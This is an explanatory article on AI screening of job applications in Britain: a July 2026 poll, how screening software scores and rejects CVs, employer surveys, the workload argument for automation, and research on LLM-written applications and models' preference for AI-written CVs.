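# Workers' objections to AI screening of job applications

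## The July 2026 poll and the practice it asked about

AI screening of job applications is the use of software that learns from data or interprets text to score, rank or reject applications before a person reads them, or without anyone reading them. Employers have adopted it quickly, and much of the public dislikes it. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* (6 August 2026) cited an opinion poll in which 64% of British adults called the practice unacceptable.

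YouGov, a British polling company, asked 4,926 adults in Great Britain on 30 July whether it is "acceptable or unacceptable" for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". In the poll, 64% said unacceptable and 26% said acceptable, according to The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is ‘unacceptable’* (2026). About one in ten picked neither answer.

These numbers are solid for a poll. A random sample of this size would land within about 1.3 percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. YouGov does not draw random samples of the whole population. YouGov (2021) described its method as online interviews with panel members who have agreed to take surveys, and people who join panels may differ from people who don't. Still, a panel would have to be very unusual to turn an even split into 64% to 26%. A bigger concern is how little thought the question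 invited.

YouGov asks a large sample three or four topical questions on most weekdays, according to its *Daily results*. On the day it asked about AI screening, it also asked whether people hoped for another heatwave. Respondents reacted quickly to one sentence, with nobody available to explain what AI does with a CV.

In middle-class households 30% of respondents found the practice acceptable, compared with 20% in working-class households. Pollsters usually grade a British household from A to E by the occupation of its chief income earner, then count grades A, B and C1 as middle class and C2, D and E as working class. Ofcom's *Adults News Consumption Survey F2F questionnaire* uses this method. The grade applies to the whole household, so a graduate living at home and looking for a first job takes the class of whichever parent earns more. A ten-point gap in a sample this large is too wide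 to attribute to chance, but it does not show that people in manual jobs encounter AI screening more often or fare worse when they do.

The new prime minister had put the subject in the news. LabourList's *Andy Burnham becomes Prime Minister* (2026) came out on 23 July, and within about a week Burnham was discussing recruitment on a careers podcast, *Jimmy's Jobs of the Future*. According to Futurescot, which printed the fullest version of his remarks, he mentioned AI and the "sifting of applications", said that recruitment since the pandemic did not seem to be "becoming fairer", and drew on his own children's experience: "It just does feel harder these days to make that breakthrough". He was giving his impression, without figures, and had championed Greater Manchester as a testing ground for AI only that March. Sellers of recruitment software soon objected, including the chief executive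 of Oleeo. *Oleeo chief defends AI screening as 2.5 jobseekers chase each vacancy* (Young, 2026) reports his argument that recruiters need the tools.

Burnham also complained about job interviews over Zoom and Teams. "How does a young person shine in that situation?" he asked, as quoted in The News International's *Zoom interviews fail young job seekers* (2026), published on the day of the poll. YouGov asked respondents which format they would want if they had an interview tomorrow, and 70% chose face to face, 16% video and 6% telephone. Between 22% and 24% of people in the age groups under 50 preferred a remote interview, compared with 11% of those aged 50 to 64 and 4% of those over 65. TechRadar reported no notable difference between regions, although support for face-to-face interviews was 60% in London and 73% in the rest of the south, a wider gap than the class gap on AI.

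TechRadar conflated the two complaints, but a live video call has a human interviewer. *Automated Job Interviews and the Implications for Young Jobseekers*, a University of Sussex publication, classes such calls as interviews without AI decision-making tools. The 70% figure concerns video versus in-person interviews, so it does not strengthen the 64% finding.

### What the poll can show

YouGov's result is good evidence that most adults in Great Britain, when asked without preparation, dislike the idea of AI narrowing down job applicants. TechRadar claimed much more than that in its headline.

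YouGov polled adults in general, not just workers, including pensioners and others who will never apply for a job again. The oldest respondents were the least willing to be interviewed remotely, so the average for all adults overstates the objection to remote interviews among people of working age. Opinion on AI screening could follow the same pattern or the opposite one. Job seekers may well have different views from adults in general. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), commissioned by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was based on focus groups with just 33 job seekers. The ICO concluded from it that people were "generally comfortable" with automated filtering of CVs.

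YouGov asked for opinions, so its poll can't establish whether workers are "hitting back". That would require evidence of what applicants do, such as withdrawing, complaining or suing. A person can think AI screening unacceptable and still apply because they need the income and the other employers in the trade use the same software.

Many employers are well past planning to use AI in recruitment. The ICO took evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment probably already rely on decisions that no person meaningfully takes part in. The employers who gave evidence volunteered, so they are not a cross-section. A podcast presenter for the CIPD, the British professional body for personnel managers, put the share of organisations using AI to help choose new staff at a third.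 *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a finding from Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing tools, that 87% of hiring managers use AI in at least one part of recruitment, most often to screen applications. Some of the gap between the two figures must come from counting different things, since the first is for organisations that use AI to choose people and the second is for managers who use it anywhere in the process.

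The word "plans" is partly accurate, since employers do seem to want to use AI more. The News International cites LinkedIn data in which 89% of UK recruiters intend to increase their use of AI this year. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives the same figure for a different LinkedIn finding, that AI shortens the time it takes to fill a vacancy, so one of the two claims may be a garbled version of the other.

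The wording of YouGov's question is a harder problem than the wording of the headline, because "help narrow down" covers very different uses of software. Suppose a hospital receives 800 applications for ten posts. One program might rank them so that a recruiter starts with the most promising and reads them all, while another might reject 700 with nobody looking. The ICO treats the first use, in which software only supports a human decision-maker, as decision-support, and the law gives applicants extra protection when the software makes the decision itself. A respondent who answered "unacceptable" could have had either use in mind. The difference matters to people when a pollster spells it out. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 41% opposed any role for AI in reviewing applications, but 71% opposed its use in making the final choice, as Tech Brew (2023) reported.

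YouGov also didn't specify what would happen without the AI. A respondent might have imagined a conscientious manager reading every CV. But the hospital's actual alternative to software might be a tired recruiter who gives each CV a few seconds, or closing the advertisement after the first hundred replies. Someone who would prefer the conscientious manager to AI screening might still accept AI screening over closing the advertisement early. The 64% figure doesn't show which comparison people were making.

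### Where AI enters the hiring process

A vacancy normally passes through four stages: application, screening, interview and offer. For example, a building firm might advertise for a payroll clerk and receive 400 applications, each with a form and a CV. A person or a program then screens the applications, cutting the 400 applicants down to a number the firm has time to meet. The firm interviews those people and offers one the job.

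Only one in 20 job applications in Ireland reaches an interview, and AI filtering rejects the vast majority, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026). At that rate, the building firm would interview 20 people and reject 380 based on their paperwork.

Employers can use AI at any point in this sequence, and even before it begins. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, the UK government's guidance for employers, lists sourcing, screening, interview and selection as stages where organisations already use it. Sourcing means finding candidates. The law firm Ashfords gives the examples of software that recommends people for a role or helps to write the job description. A government blog post, *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data-driven tools* (2021), adds targeted advertising on social media. A qualified clerk who never sees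 the building firm's advertisement misses out on the job just as a rejected applicant does, but there is no application to screen.

Software can score CVs and set tests, and in interviews it can transcribe the conversation, ask the questions or grade the answers. Browne Jacobson describes the typical automated journey as AI screening of the CV, then testing, then a video interview in which candidates record their answers without a human interviewer. An applicant could get through most of this process before meeting anyone. YouGov's phrase about narrowing down applicants fits nearly every step, so some respondents may have been objecting to a robot interviewer.

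AI screening, as defined at the start, is narrower. It concerns the application itself and requires software that does more than follow a fixed instruction, which excludes several related tools.

The software that applicants most often blame is probably the applicant tracking system, the database in which an employer receives, sorts and processes applications. It may or may not contain AI. An employer can use one simply to store 400 CVs and send the same rejection email to 380 applicants.

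Application forms often include a knockout question, which rules out any applicant who gives the wrong answer. The building firm might ask whether applicants have the legal right to work in the UK and reject anyone who answers "no". No AI is involved. The ICO says a filter of this kind works by "enforcing a static rule", without evaluating the candidate's information.

Keyword search is closer to the border of what counts as AI. A recruiter types "payroll", and the system brings up the CVs that contain the word. It will miss the applicant who "ran the monthly wages for 60 staff". Newer software can catch that applicant because it processes the meaning of ordinary language. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can take in both the CV and the job description and write a judgement of how well they fit. Usage varies, and SHRM, an American association of personnel managers,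 places tools that sift CVs against keywords and criteria at the basic end of the range of AI in recruitment. But it is useful to treat plain keyword search separately, because an employer can say exactly why an application failed a rule that a person wrote, while even the people who bought the software may find it difficult to explain a result based on past data or an interpretation of a text.

Applicants can rarely tell which of these tools was used on their application. A rejection that arrives at three in the morning looks like AI, but it may have been triggered by one disqualifying answer on the form. Surveys and press reports may also count filters that use no AI as "AI filtering".

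The AI interview comes at a later stage than screening, and software conducts it, scores it, or both. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes the asynchronous interview, in which applicants submit answers through an online platform without dealing with an interviewer, and notes that employers now widely use AI to assess those answers. An AI interview at least gives applicants a chance to speak, and it judges their speech and conduct on camera, whereas screening judges only the form and the CV. People could reasonably accept one and refuse the other. Press coverage does not always make the distinction clear. In November 2026 TechRadar ran a story about workers "pushing back", *'It would make me think twice about applying'* (Hale, 2026). Its headline closely resembles the August one, but its subject was AI interviews.

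The London law firm Mishcon de Reya has combined screening and interviewing. HRreview's *Law firm introduces AI interviews for graduates in hiring first* reports that, at the earliest stage of graduate hiring, applicants now answer an AI chatbot's tailored questions in a virtual interview instead of completing a standard form. Because this interview also screens applicants, objections to either practice could apply to it.

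## How screening software decides who goes forward

A typical system analyses an application for certain words, skills or qualifications and gives it a score. A high score may lead to an interview, and a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before any recruiter has looked at the application. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes the steps in that order. Maya, for example, is one of the 400 people who applied to be the building firm's payroll clerk. She has run a hotel's payroll for six years, and she uploads her CV as a file.

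### From a file to a form

The software first copies the text out of the file and sorts it into database fields such as employer, job title, dates and qualifications. It can make serious mistakes at this step. More than a decade ago, the research firm Bersin & Associates wrote an ideal CV for a clinical scientist's job and submitted it to Taleo, then a leading applicant tracking system. The system lost one of the candidate's jobs because the date came before the employer's name, missed several degrees, and rated the CV a 43% match, according to CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems*. The same article warned applicants never to send a PDF. Software has improved since then. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report*, hiring managers most often named simple text-based PDFs as the format that works well, but 21% still said that formatting or parsing problems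 made CVs harder to review.

Knockout questions, which don't require AI, also come early. Maya has the right to work in the UK, so she passes. When an applicant gives a disqualifying answer, the employer can have a person check it or let the software reject the applicant automatically. One of 25 American recruiters interviewed for Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, a vice president of human resources, estimated that a single question about US residence and visa sponsorship removes about 30% of applicants for technical roles.

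In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of research on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that once the system has dropped a qualified person, even a perfect ranking cannot bring them back. They also warn against treating missing information as a failure to qualify, as when an applicant's degree is lost from the record and the applicant is treated as having none.

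### What the score measures

The next step is to score Maya's CV, which vendors do in several ways. The simplest is to compare its words with those in the job description. Suppose the description contains four distinct terms that matter and Maya's CV contains nine, with three in common. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, divides the number of shared terms by the square root of the product of the two counts, which gives 3 ÷ √(4 × 9) = 0.5. If Maya replaces one of her six other terms with the fourth term in the description, the score rises to 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, even though her career hasn't changed.

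Vendors have refined this method. Jon Ciampi, a former manager at a maker of applicant tracking systems, told CIO that the systems gave most weight to phrases that were rare in the employer's other advertisements, so "payroll" would count for more than "team player". Newer software turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and compares the lists. The software still judges applicants by how closely their text resembles the job description, and a weak candidate can achieve that resemblance by copying it.

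Another approach uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. The building firm might label the CVs of its current payroll staff as successes and a set of other CVs as failures. The program finds the features that best separate the two groups and estimates how likely a new CV is to belong with the successes. The vendor pymetrics built models this way, but instead of CVs it used computer games played by an employer's good performers.

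A classifier trained on a firm's current employees favours applicants who resemble them. If a building company's clerks all came from other building companies, the classifier may reward a background in construction whether or not it helps anyone run a payroll. The firm also doesn't know how the people it turned away would have performed. Zhao and Wei raise a related problem with models trained on past applications, which is that the data don't show whether people who didn't apply were unqualified, didn't want the job or never saw it.

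An employer can instead give an LLM the job description, a list of criteria and the CV, and instruct it to grade the CV on each criterion. An advantage of this method is that the employer writes the criteria and can read them afterwards. The grades depend on how the model interprets what is written in the CV, so a skill that Maya has but never mentions doesn't raise her grade unless the employer tells the model how to handle gaps. Zhao and Wei recommend marking each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown and citing the passage of the CV that justifies the mark. The model can give a fluent explanation even when it has made up the evidence.

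Many products combine these methods. Keyword search and fixed filters remain useful at high volume. Some companies use an LLM to extract a job's requirements and a smaller, cheaper model to rank the applicants.

### How a reworded CV can fail

Suppose the building firm's software grades applicants from 0 to 1 on four criteria and multiplies each grade by a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the threshold is 0.70. The system receives Maya's CV and a second version that describes an identical career in different words.

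| Criterion | Weight | Grade, first version | Points | Grade, second version | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of running a payroll | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of payroll software | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Payroll qualification | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Experience in construction | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.71 | | 0.68 |

The first version passes narrowly and the second fails. The only difference is that the first names the software Maya used, while the second says she "processed wages on the company's system". The first version would also have failed if its grade on the second criterion had been below about 0.47.

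The weights matter as much as the wording. If the firm moved 0.1 of the weight from payroll experience to construction experience, even Maya's first version would score only 0.62. The recruiter may set the weights instead of the software vendor. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes scores built this way, with weights for qualities such as being adaptable or resourceful. Because the points are added up, a strong grade can make up for a weak one, which is how Maya passes with nothing for construction. A knockout question about construction would have removed her at once.

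These figures are invented. The campaign group Privacy International has tested two real products to see how steady their scores are.

### Sorting, recommending and rejecting

How much a score of 0.68 hurts Maya depends on how the firm uses it, and critics often treat the possible uses as the same. The firm might use the score only to set the order in which a recruiter reads applications. If the recruiter reads all 400, the lower score moves Maya down a few places and perhaps has no other effect.

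Many recruiters stop reading applications long before the end of the list. When a job gets a hundred applications, the top 10 or 20 usually supply enough people to interview, according to Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025). The recruiter never opens the rest, and once the job is filled, uses the system to send all those applicants a rejection email. If the building firm's recruiter stopped after 20 applications and the twentieth had scored 0.80, the recruiter would not read either version of Maya's CV.

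Software can also recommend whom to take forward and leave the choice to a manager. The ICO describes an employer whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In another of the regulator's examples, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, along with other material such as CVs, and then decides. Both employers could truthfully say a person makes the choice.

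Finally, the firm can set the system to reject applicants without anyone reading their applications. Enhancv gives two examples: rejecting any CV with a match score below 75%, or any CV that shows fewer than seven of ten required skills. If the building firm applied such a rule at its threshold of 0.70, the wording of one line would decide whether Maya was rejected.

The three cases call for different remedies, though an applicant who receives the same email in each may see no reason to distinguish them. If the software sorts applications, hiring a second recruiter would get more of them read, but it wouldn't help someone the software rejects automatically.

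### How many employers do it

Most of the figures come from companies that sell to applicants or recruiters. CV-Library, a British job site, surveyed recruiters and job seekers for *1 in 3 recruiters admit AI tools is filtering out top talent* and found that 83% of recruiters use AI to speed up hiring and 28% use it to manage high volumes of applications. IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) reports a sample of 424 recruiters and employers.

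Neither percentage measures AI screening. A recruiter can speed up hiring by having AI write the job description, the task CV-Library's respondents thought it did best. Yet The Global Recruiter's *AI leads to missed candidates* reported the 28% as the share of recruiters relying on AI "to screen applications". CV-Library also reported that 53% of job seekers believe AI has rejected them without human review, but applicants have no way of knowing whether a person reviewed their application.

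In Resume Genius's Insights Report, which Workplace Journal's *A third of managers rely on applicant tracking systems* (2026) covered in February, 35% of 1,000 American hiring managers said their companies used AI to screen or rank applications. In a survey that Resume Genius (2026) launched in June, the figure for screening was 58%. The company's *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) presents this as a rise from 35% in 2025. Some of that rise may be real, but the February respondents were all directly responsible for hiring, while the June survey also included other members of hiring teams. The June report also gives its sample as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another.

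Zinc, which sells background checks, surveyed 1,000 HR and recruitment staff in Britain, and 62% said they relied on AI to screen candidates (The Global Recruiter, *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*).

The figures for automatic rejection vary even more. The highest comes from MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026). The company sells CV-writing tools, as do Resume Genius and Enhancv.

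| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyPerfectResume | 1,000 US personnel staff | AI rejects applicants before a person sees them | 65% |
| Zinc, in The Global Recruiter | 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment staff | They "automate rejections entirely" | 37% |
| Resume Genius, February | 1,000 US hiring managers | The applicant tracking system screens out applications by criteria they set | 37% |
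| Resume Genius, February | The same | AI screens out some candidates by rules people set | 19% |
| Resume Genius, February | The same | AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review | 6% |
| Enhancv | 25 US recruiters | The system rejects CVs automatically because of their content | 8% |

MyPerfectResume got the 65% by adding up all respondents who said AI rejects at least 1% of applicants at their employer. Of all respondents, 26% said it rejects between 1% and 25% of applicants, 25% said 26% to 50%, 11% said 51% to 75%, and 3% said more than 75%. An employer whose software rejects 1% of applicants therefore counts the same as one whose software rejects 90%. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* that another 5% said AI rejects nobody and 27% do not use AI in hiring. Some respondents may have counted knockout questions as AI.

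Survey answers can depend heavily on what the software is called. The hiring managers Resume Genius surveyed were almost twice as likely to report screening out applicants by set criteria when the statement was about the applicant tracking system as when it was about AI, although the software may be the same. Zinc's phrase about automating rejections is also ambiguous, because recruiters who choose whom to reject by hand and let software send the emails might say they automate rejections.

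Enhancv's interviews give more detail about how recruiters set up their systems, but 25 people are too few for a reliable percentage. Even in a random sample of that size, finding two recruiters who reject applicants automatically would be consistent with a true share of about 1% to 26%. The count is also uncertain, because Enhancv says the two used Bullhorn and BambooHR but then mentions a recruiter who automatically rejects low scorers in a third system, Phenom.

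The Institute of Student Employers, a membership body, has less reason to exaggerate. *5 trends you need to know from ISE's recruitment survey 2025* (Institute of Student Employers, 2025) found that employers very rarely used AI alone at any stage. The highest rate was 15%, for game-based assessments. Automation was much more common, with more than half of employers letting automated systems fully manage some part of testing. The survey covered 155 employers who handled over 1.8 million applications (Isherwood, *Early careers recruitment in 2025*, 2025). It covers only recruitment of students and school leavers, and it predates the 2026 surveys.

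On this evidence, AI screening is common, and many employers let software reject applicants under rules that a person wrote. Far fewer say they let AI reject applicants based on its own assessment. Employers may unintentionally understate how often this happens. Most of those who spoke to the ICO believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring applicants.

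### The claim that 75% of CVs never reach a person

Careers advice has repeated this figure for more than a decade. A US government careers page, NIH's *The Resume Black Hole*, credits it to TopResume, a CV-writing company. The figure can be traced further back to Preptel, which sold help with getting past applicant tracking systems. Preptel's founder was Ciampi, the former software manager who explained keyword scoring to CIO.

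In an early and different version of the claim, Preptel said in CIO that tracking systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview". A person may still have read the CV of a candidate who gets no interview, and most applications end without one. In Ireland, 19 in 20 do. By 2014 the figure had become a rejection rate, which Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) said probably came from a Preptel study. According to HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants*, a 2019 CNBC headline then said that people never read 75% of CVs.

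Nobody seems to have found the study. According to HiringThing, the personnel consultant Christine Assaf traced the number to Preptel, which had closed in August 2013, and found no research behind it. HiringThing sells tracking software and has an interest in defending it, but CIO and Fortune also attribute the number to Preptel, independently of Assaf. Ciampi's numbers also varied. In a March 2012 press release, which RecruitingDaily's *How to Beat the Automated Resume Screening System and Get Hired* (2012) reproduced, he gave the average applicant a 4 to 5% chance of a "hit" from computer selection.

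MyPerfectResume's survey does not support the 75% figure, even though its headline is the most alarming of the recent ones. If every respondent's AI rejected the highest share in the range they chose, and employers who gave no share counted as zero, the average employer's AI would reject about 30% of applicants. Among employers who use AI in hiring, the average would be about 41%. These are averages across employers, so they could understate the share of all applications rejected if the biggest recruiters reject the most.

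For a popular vacancy, the share of CVs that nobody reads can easily exceed 75%. Oregon State University's recruiter who reads 10 or 20 applications out of a hundred leaves 80 or 90 unopened. One recruiter told Enhancv that some of her company's vacancies attract over a thousand CVs, and that if the first 300 or so include strong candidates, interviews will probably begin before anyone looks at the rest. In that case, the later applications go unread because of when they arrived, and no software has judged them.

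## The employers' case: more applications than people can read

Employers defend AI screening on the grounds that they receive more applications than anyone has time to read. Without software, they argue, people would read applications hurriedly or not at all. If the building firm's recruiter stops after 20 CVs, for example, Maya loses her chance even though no software has judged her. Defenders say that software applies the same standard to every application, and they conclude that AI screening is fairer than what it replaces.

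Charles Hipps, the founder and chief executive of Oleeo, made most of this argument in his reply to Burnham. Young quoted him as saying, "Removing technology would not give recruiters additional hours to consider every application." He added that recruiters were sifting people quickly by their qualifications, previous employers and job titles long before AI. Oleeo sells AI-powered applicant tracking software to NHS trusts and police forces, among others, and would lose business if employers took the prime minister's advice.

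The Recruitment and Employment Confederation (REC), the trade body for British recruitment agencies, was more conciliatory. Its chief membership and innovation officer, Maxine Bligh, said many recruiters would agree with Burnham that new technology must not come at the expense of fairness and transparency. She added that the industry is worth £40 billion to the UK economy. Martyn Redstone of Warden AI, a company that checks AI hiring tools, agreed with Burnham that young people find it hard to get work but called his solution "entirely backwards". Euan Cameron, whose Glasgow company Willo sells a candidate screening platform, blamed a shortage of entry-level jobs, according to Futurescot. All four make their living from recruitment or recruitment software, but they may still be right, and parts of their argument can be checked with arithmetic.

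### How long the reading takes

Hipps cited official figures showing 2.5 unemployed people for every vacancy in March to May 2026, up from 2.3 a year earlier. This ratio is a poor measure of a recruiter's workload, which depends on how many applications each person sends and includes applications from people who already have jobs. If each unemployed person applied for one job, a vacancy would attract two or three applications from them on average.

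Recruitment software companies count applications directly. Ashby's customers process about 291 for each person they hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). Greenhouse counts an average of 254 applicants per advertised job, according to State of AI's *The AI Labs Are Selling Your Applicants a Perfect Résumé* (2026). Employers who buy such software probably receive more applications than those who don't.

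The table assumes that an application takes 30 seconds to glance at, three minutes to read properly and ten minutes to compare carefully with the job's criteria. Hipps gives Sopra Steria, a technology services company, as an example of an employer that needed help. The last row uses the average number of applications per employer in the Institute of Student Employers' survey, in which 155 employers received 1.8 million applications.

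| Case | Applications | At 30 seconds | At 3 minutes | At 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hire at Ashby's average | 291 | 2.4 hours | 14.6 hours | 48.5 hours |
| The building firm's payroll clerk | 400 | 3.3 hours | 20 hours | 67 hours |
| Sopra Steria | 1,100 | 9 hours | 55 hours | 183 hours |
| Average employer of students and school leavers | 11,600 | 97 hours | 580 hours | 1,933 hours |

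The building firm could read every application properly in 20 hours. At £20 an hour, that would cost £400, which is small next to a payroll clerk's annual salary. The average employer in the student survey would need one person to read full-time for more than 15 weeks. A recruiter filling 20 vacancies, each with Greenhouse's average number of applications, would have 5,080 to read, which would take almost seven weeks.

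The claim that nobody has time to read all the applications holds for large employers and busy recruiters with their present staff, but it is weak for a firm with one vacancy. A large employer could also hire more readers, but has decided that the reading isn't worth the money. That decision may be sensible, but applicants can reasonably dispute it.

There is better evidence for Hipps's claim about what overloaded people do. On Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks, applicants send a brief written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used records of employers' clicks to estimate how many proposals they considered for coding jobs. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 63 after it, while the number that employers considered rose only from about 12 to about 17.

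Employers also have other ways to cope. Only 21% of recruiters in CV-Library's survey used AI specifically to screen CVs, according to Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026). The rest evidently fill jobs some other way, although some may receive few applications and others may rely on knockout questions or keyword search.

### One standard for every applicant

Software that scores all 400 applications will assess Maya's, which a recruiter who stops at 20 may never reach. But Hipps defended software that offers "a prioritised view without automatically filtering anybody out". He said he too would question a system that scans for a few words and rejects people without explanation. His argument therefore doesn't cover the building firm if it rejects everyone below 0.70. Ranking also doesn't help applicants who are too far down the list for the recruiter to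 reach.

A uniform standard can also be a poor one, as when too much weight on construction experience marks down every hotel payroll clerk alike.

Hipps offered one piece of evidence about quality. He said AI halved Sopra Steria's screening time while its assessments kept "90 per cent alignment with expert human judgement", with the recruitment team making the final decisions. The 90% figure means little unless we know how many applicants the experts would have turned down. If they would have interviewed five in every 100, a program that rejected everybody would match their decisions 95% of the time. Software that matches recruiters' decisions also reproduces their prejudices and bad habits, and Hipps himself complained that manual sifting is often hasty.

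In a survey cited by Axios, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified people.

### Why the numbers rose

The weak job market explains some of the increase. British vacancies were down to 712,000 in April to June 2026, and entry-level vacancies had fallen by almost a third since late 2022, according to Young. But the number of unemployed people per vacancy rose by less than 10%, from 2.3 to 2.5, while Ashby's figure for applications per hire has almost tripled in about five years.

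Applying has also become much easier. Job sites let people send a stored CV with a few clicks, which Scott Dobroski of the job site Indeed says creates a "huge volume of noise". LLMs can now rewrite the CV and draft a new letter for each vacancy. State of AI describes an agent from the AI company Perplexity, available with a $200-a-month subscription, that searches job boards, tailors the documents and writes follow-up emails. Cheaper tools mostly send the same CV everywhere. Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, says candidates can pay about $20 for a tool that will apply to every job on his company's platform.

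LinkedIn counted more than 14,000 applications a minute in February 2026, up from about 9,500 the previous October. The New York Times had reported 11,000 a minute in the summer of 2025, so the figures don't rise steadily, but all of them are very large.

In Galdin and Silbert's data, applications for coding jobs grew after ChatGPT's release, more because of extra applicants than because each person applied more often. The number of applicants rose by 46%, and the average number of applications each of them sent rose by 23%. LLMs may have drawn in some of the extra applicants, since the share of applicants who had never been hired on the site rose from 71% to 84%.

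Crowding then leads to more crowding. If each application independently has a 5% chance of leading to an interview, an applicant needs to send 45 to have a 90% chance of at least one interview. If extra competition halves the chance to 2.5%, they need to send 91. Applicants who respond by sending more reduce everyone else's chances, and employers filter more strictly. Chait calls this an "AI doom loop".

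### What a tailored letter used to show

A letter tailored to a particular job used to take effort, and people who were good at the work and wanted it were more willing to make that effort. Economists call such a letter a costly signal, which is informative because weaker candidates find it harder or less worthwhile to produce. Once software can write a tailored letter in seconds, an employer learns much less from receiving one.

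Galdin and Silbert measured the change using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job and understood its purpose, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. They marked down proposals that were almost identical to another by the same person. To limit the cost, they graded every proposal from before ChatGPT's release but only a sample of the later ones.

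Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference between proposals) improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Prices ranged from $30 to $250. From March 2024, the same difference was worth about $15. Before LLMs, applicants who spent longer on a proposal tended to produce a more tailored one. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the relationship reversed. How well a proposal was tailored also stopped predicting which hired applicants would complete the job successfully.

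The paper's most quoted numbers come from a simulation in which Galdin and Silbert took a mathematical model of the market before LLMs and removed all written proposals, leaving employers with prices and visible records such as ratings. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, which hurt them when price became more important. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained very slightly overall, because lower pay made up for weaker hires. If permanent jobs worked the same way, most of the harm from the lost information would fall on good applicants, and employers might have little reason to restore it.

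In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the effects of that AI tool, which Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the economists could compare workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. They measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job by its cosine similarity to the job description.

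Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most. The link between a tailored letter and an employer getting in touch weakened by 52%. The drop was 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for the rest, so people who wrote their own letters also lost much of the benefit. GPT-4, a more capable general-purpose LLM than its predecessor, had come out a month earlier and may account for some of the change.

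Employers turned instead to applicants' records. The link between a worker's reputation score on the site and hearing from an employer grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, but they warn that relying on reputation may favour established workers over newcomers. This bears on Burnham's worry about young people, because a school leaver who can write a good letter still doesn't have six years of payroll work to show.

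These studies concern small freelance jobs and proposals of about 90 words. A CV for a permanent post contains facts that an employer can check, so it has probably lost less of its value. Still, the findings weaken part of the employers' case. Hipps argued that similar-sounding applications make traditional CV sifting less useful and that recruiters need evidence of skill. Software that grades the same polished text has the same problem as a person reading it, and needs other evidence to do better.

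### Rewriting the CV for the machine

Almost three in ten job seekers now write CVs and cover letters with AI recruitment software in mind, about three times last year's figure, according to a CV-Library survey reported in The Global Recruiter's *Candidates writing for AI, not recruiters* (2026). This is a modest form of pushback. These applicants still apply without complaint, but they stop treating the CV as an honest account for the employer to judge. Some will have no objection to AI screening and simply want the job.

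AI-generated applications were slowing hiring for two-thirds of UK employers, according to a survey by the recruitment company Robert Half. In a Greenhouse survey, 87% of employers in the UK and Ireland had seen applicants try new ways to get past screening, according to Kitson (2026), in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*. Most often these applicants claimed skills they didn't have, which people did long before AI, but some tried to deceive the screening software.

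Using an LLM may help even an honest applicant, because LLMs tend to choose their own prose. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang tested nine models on 2,245 CVs written by people, according to State of AI. They had models rewrite the CVs and then choose between versions, controlling for writing quality. Eight of the nine consistently chose AI-written text. GPT-4o picked its own version over the human one 82% of the time. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were up to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, which would raise a 5% chance to 8% at most.

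The effect was strongest in business fields such as sales and accounting, so Maya might benefit from paying for the right chatbot. Jiang cautioned that the results don't necessarily show discrimination in the legal sense. They come from simulations, and newer models may behave differently. But they undermine the claim that software judges everyone by one standard, since its judgment may depend partly on which LLM the applicant used.

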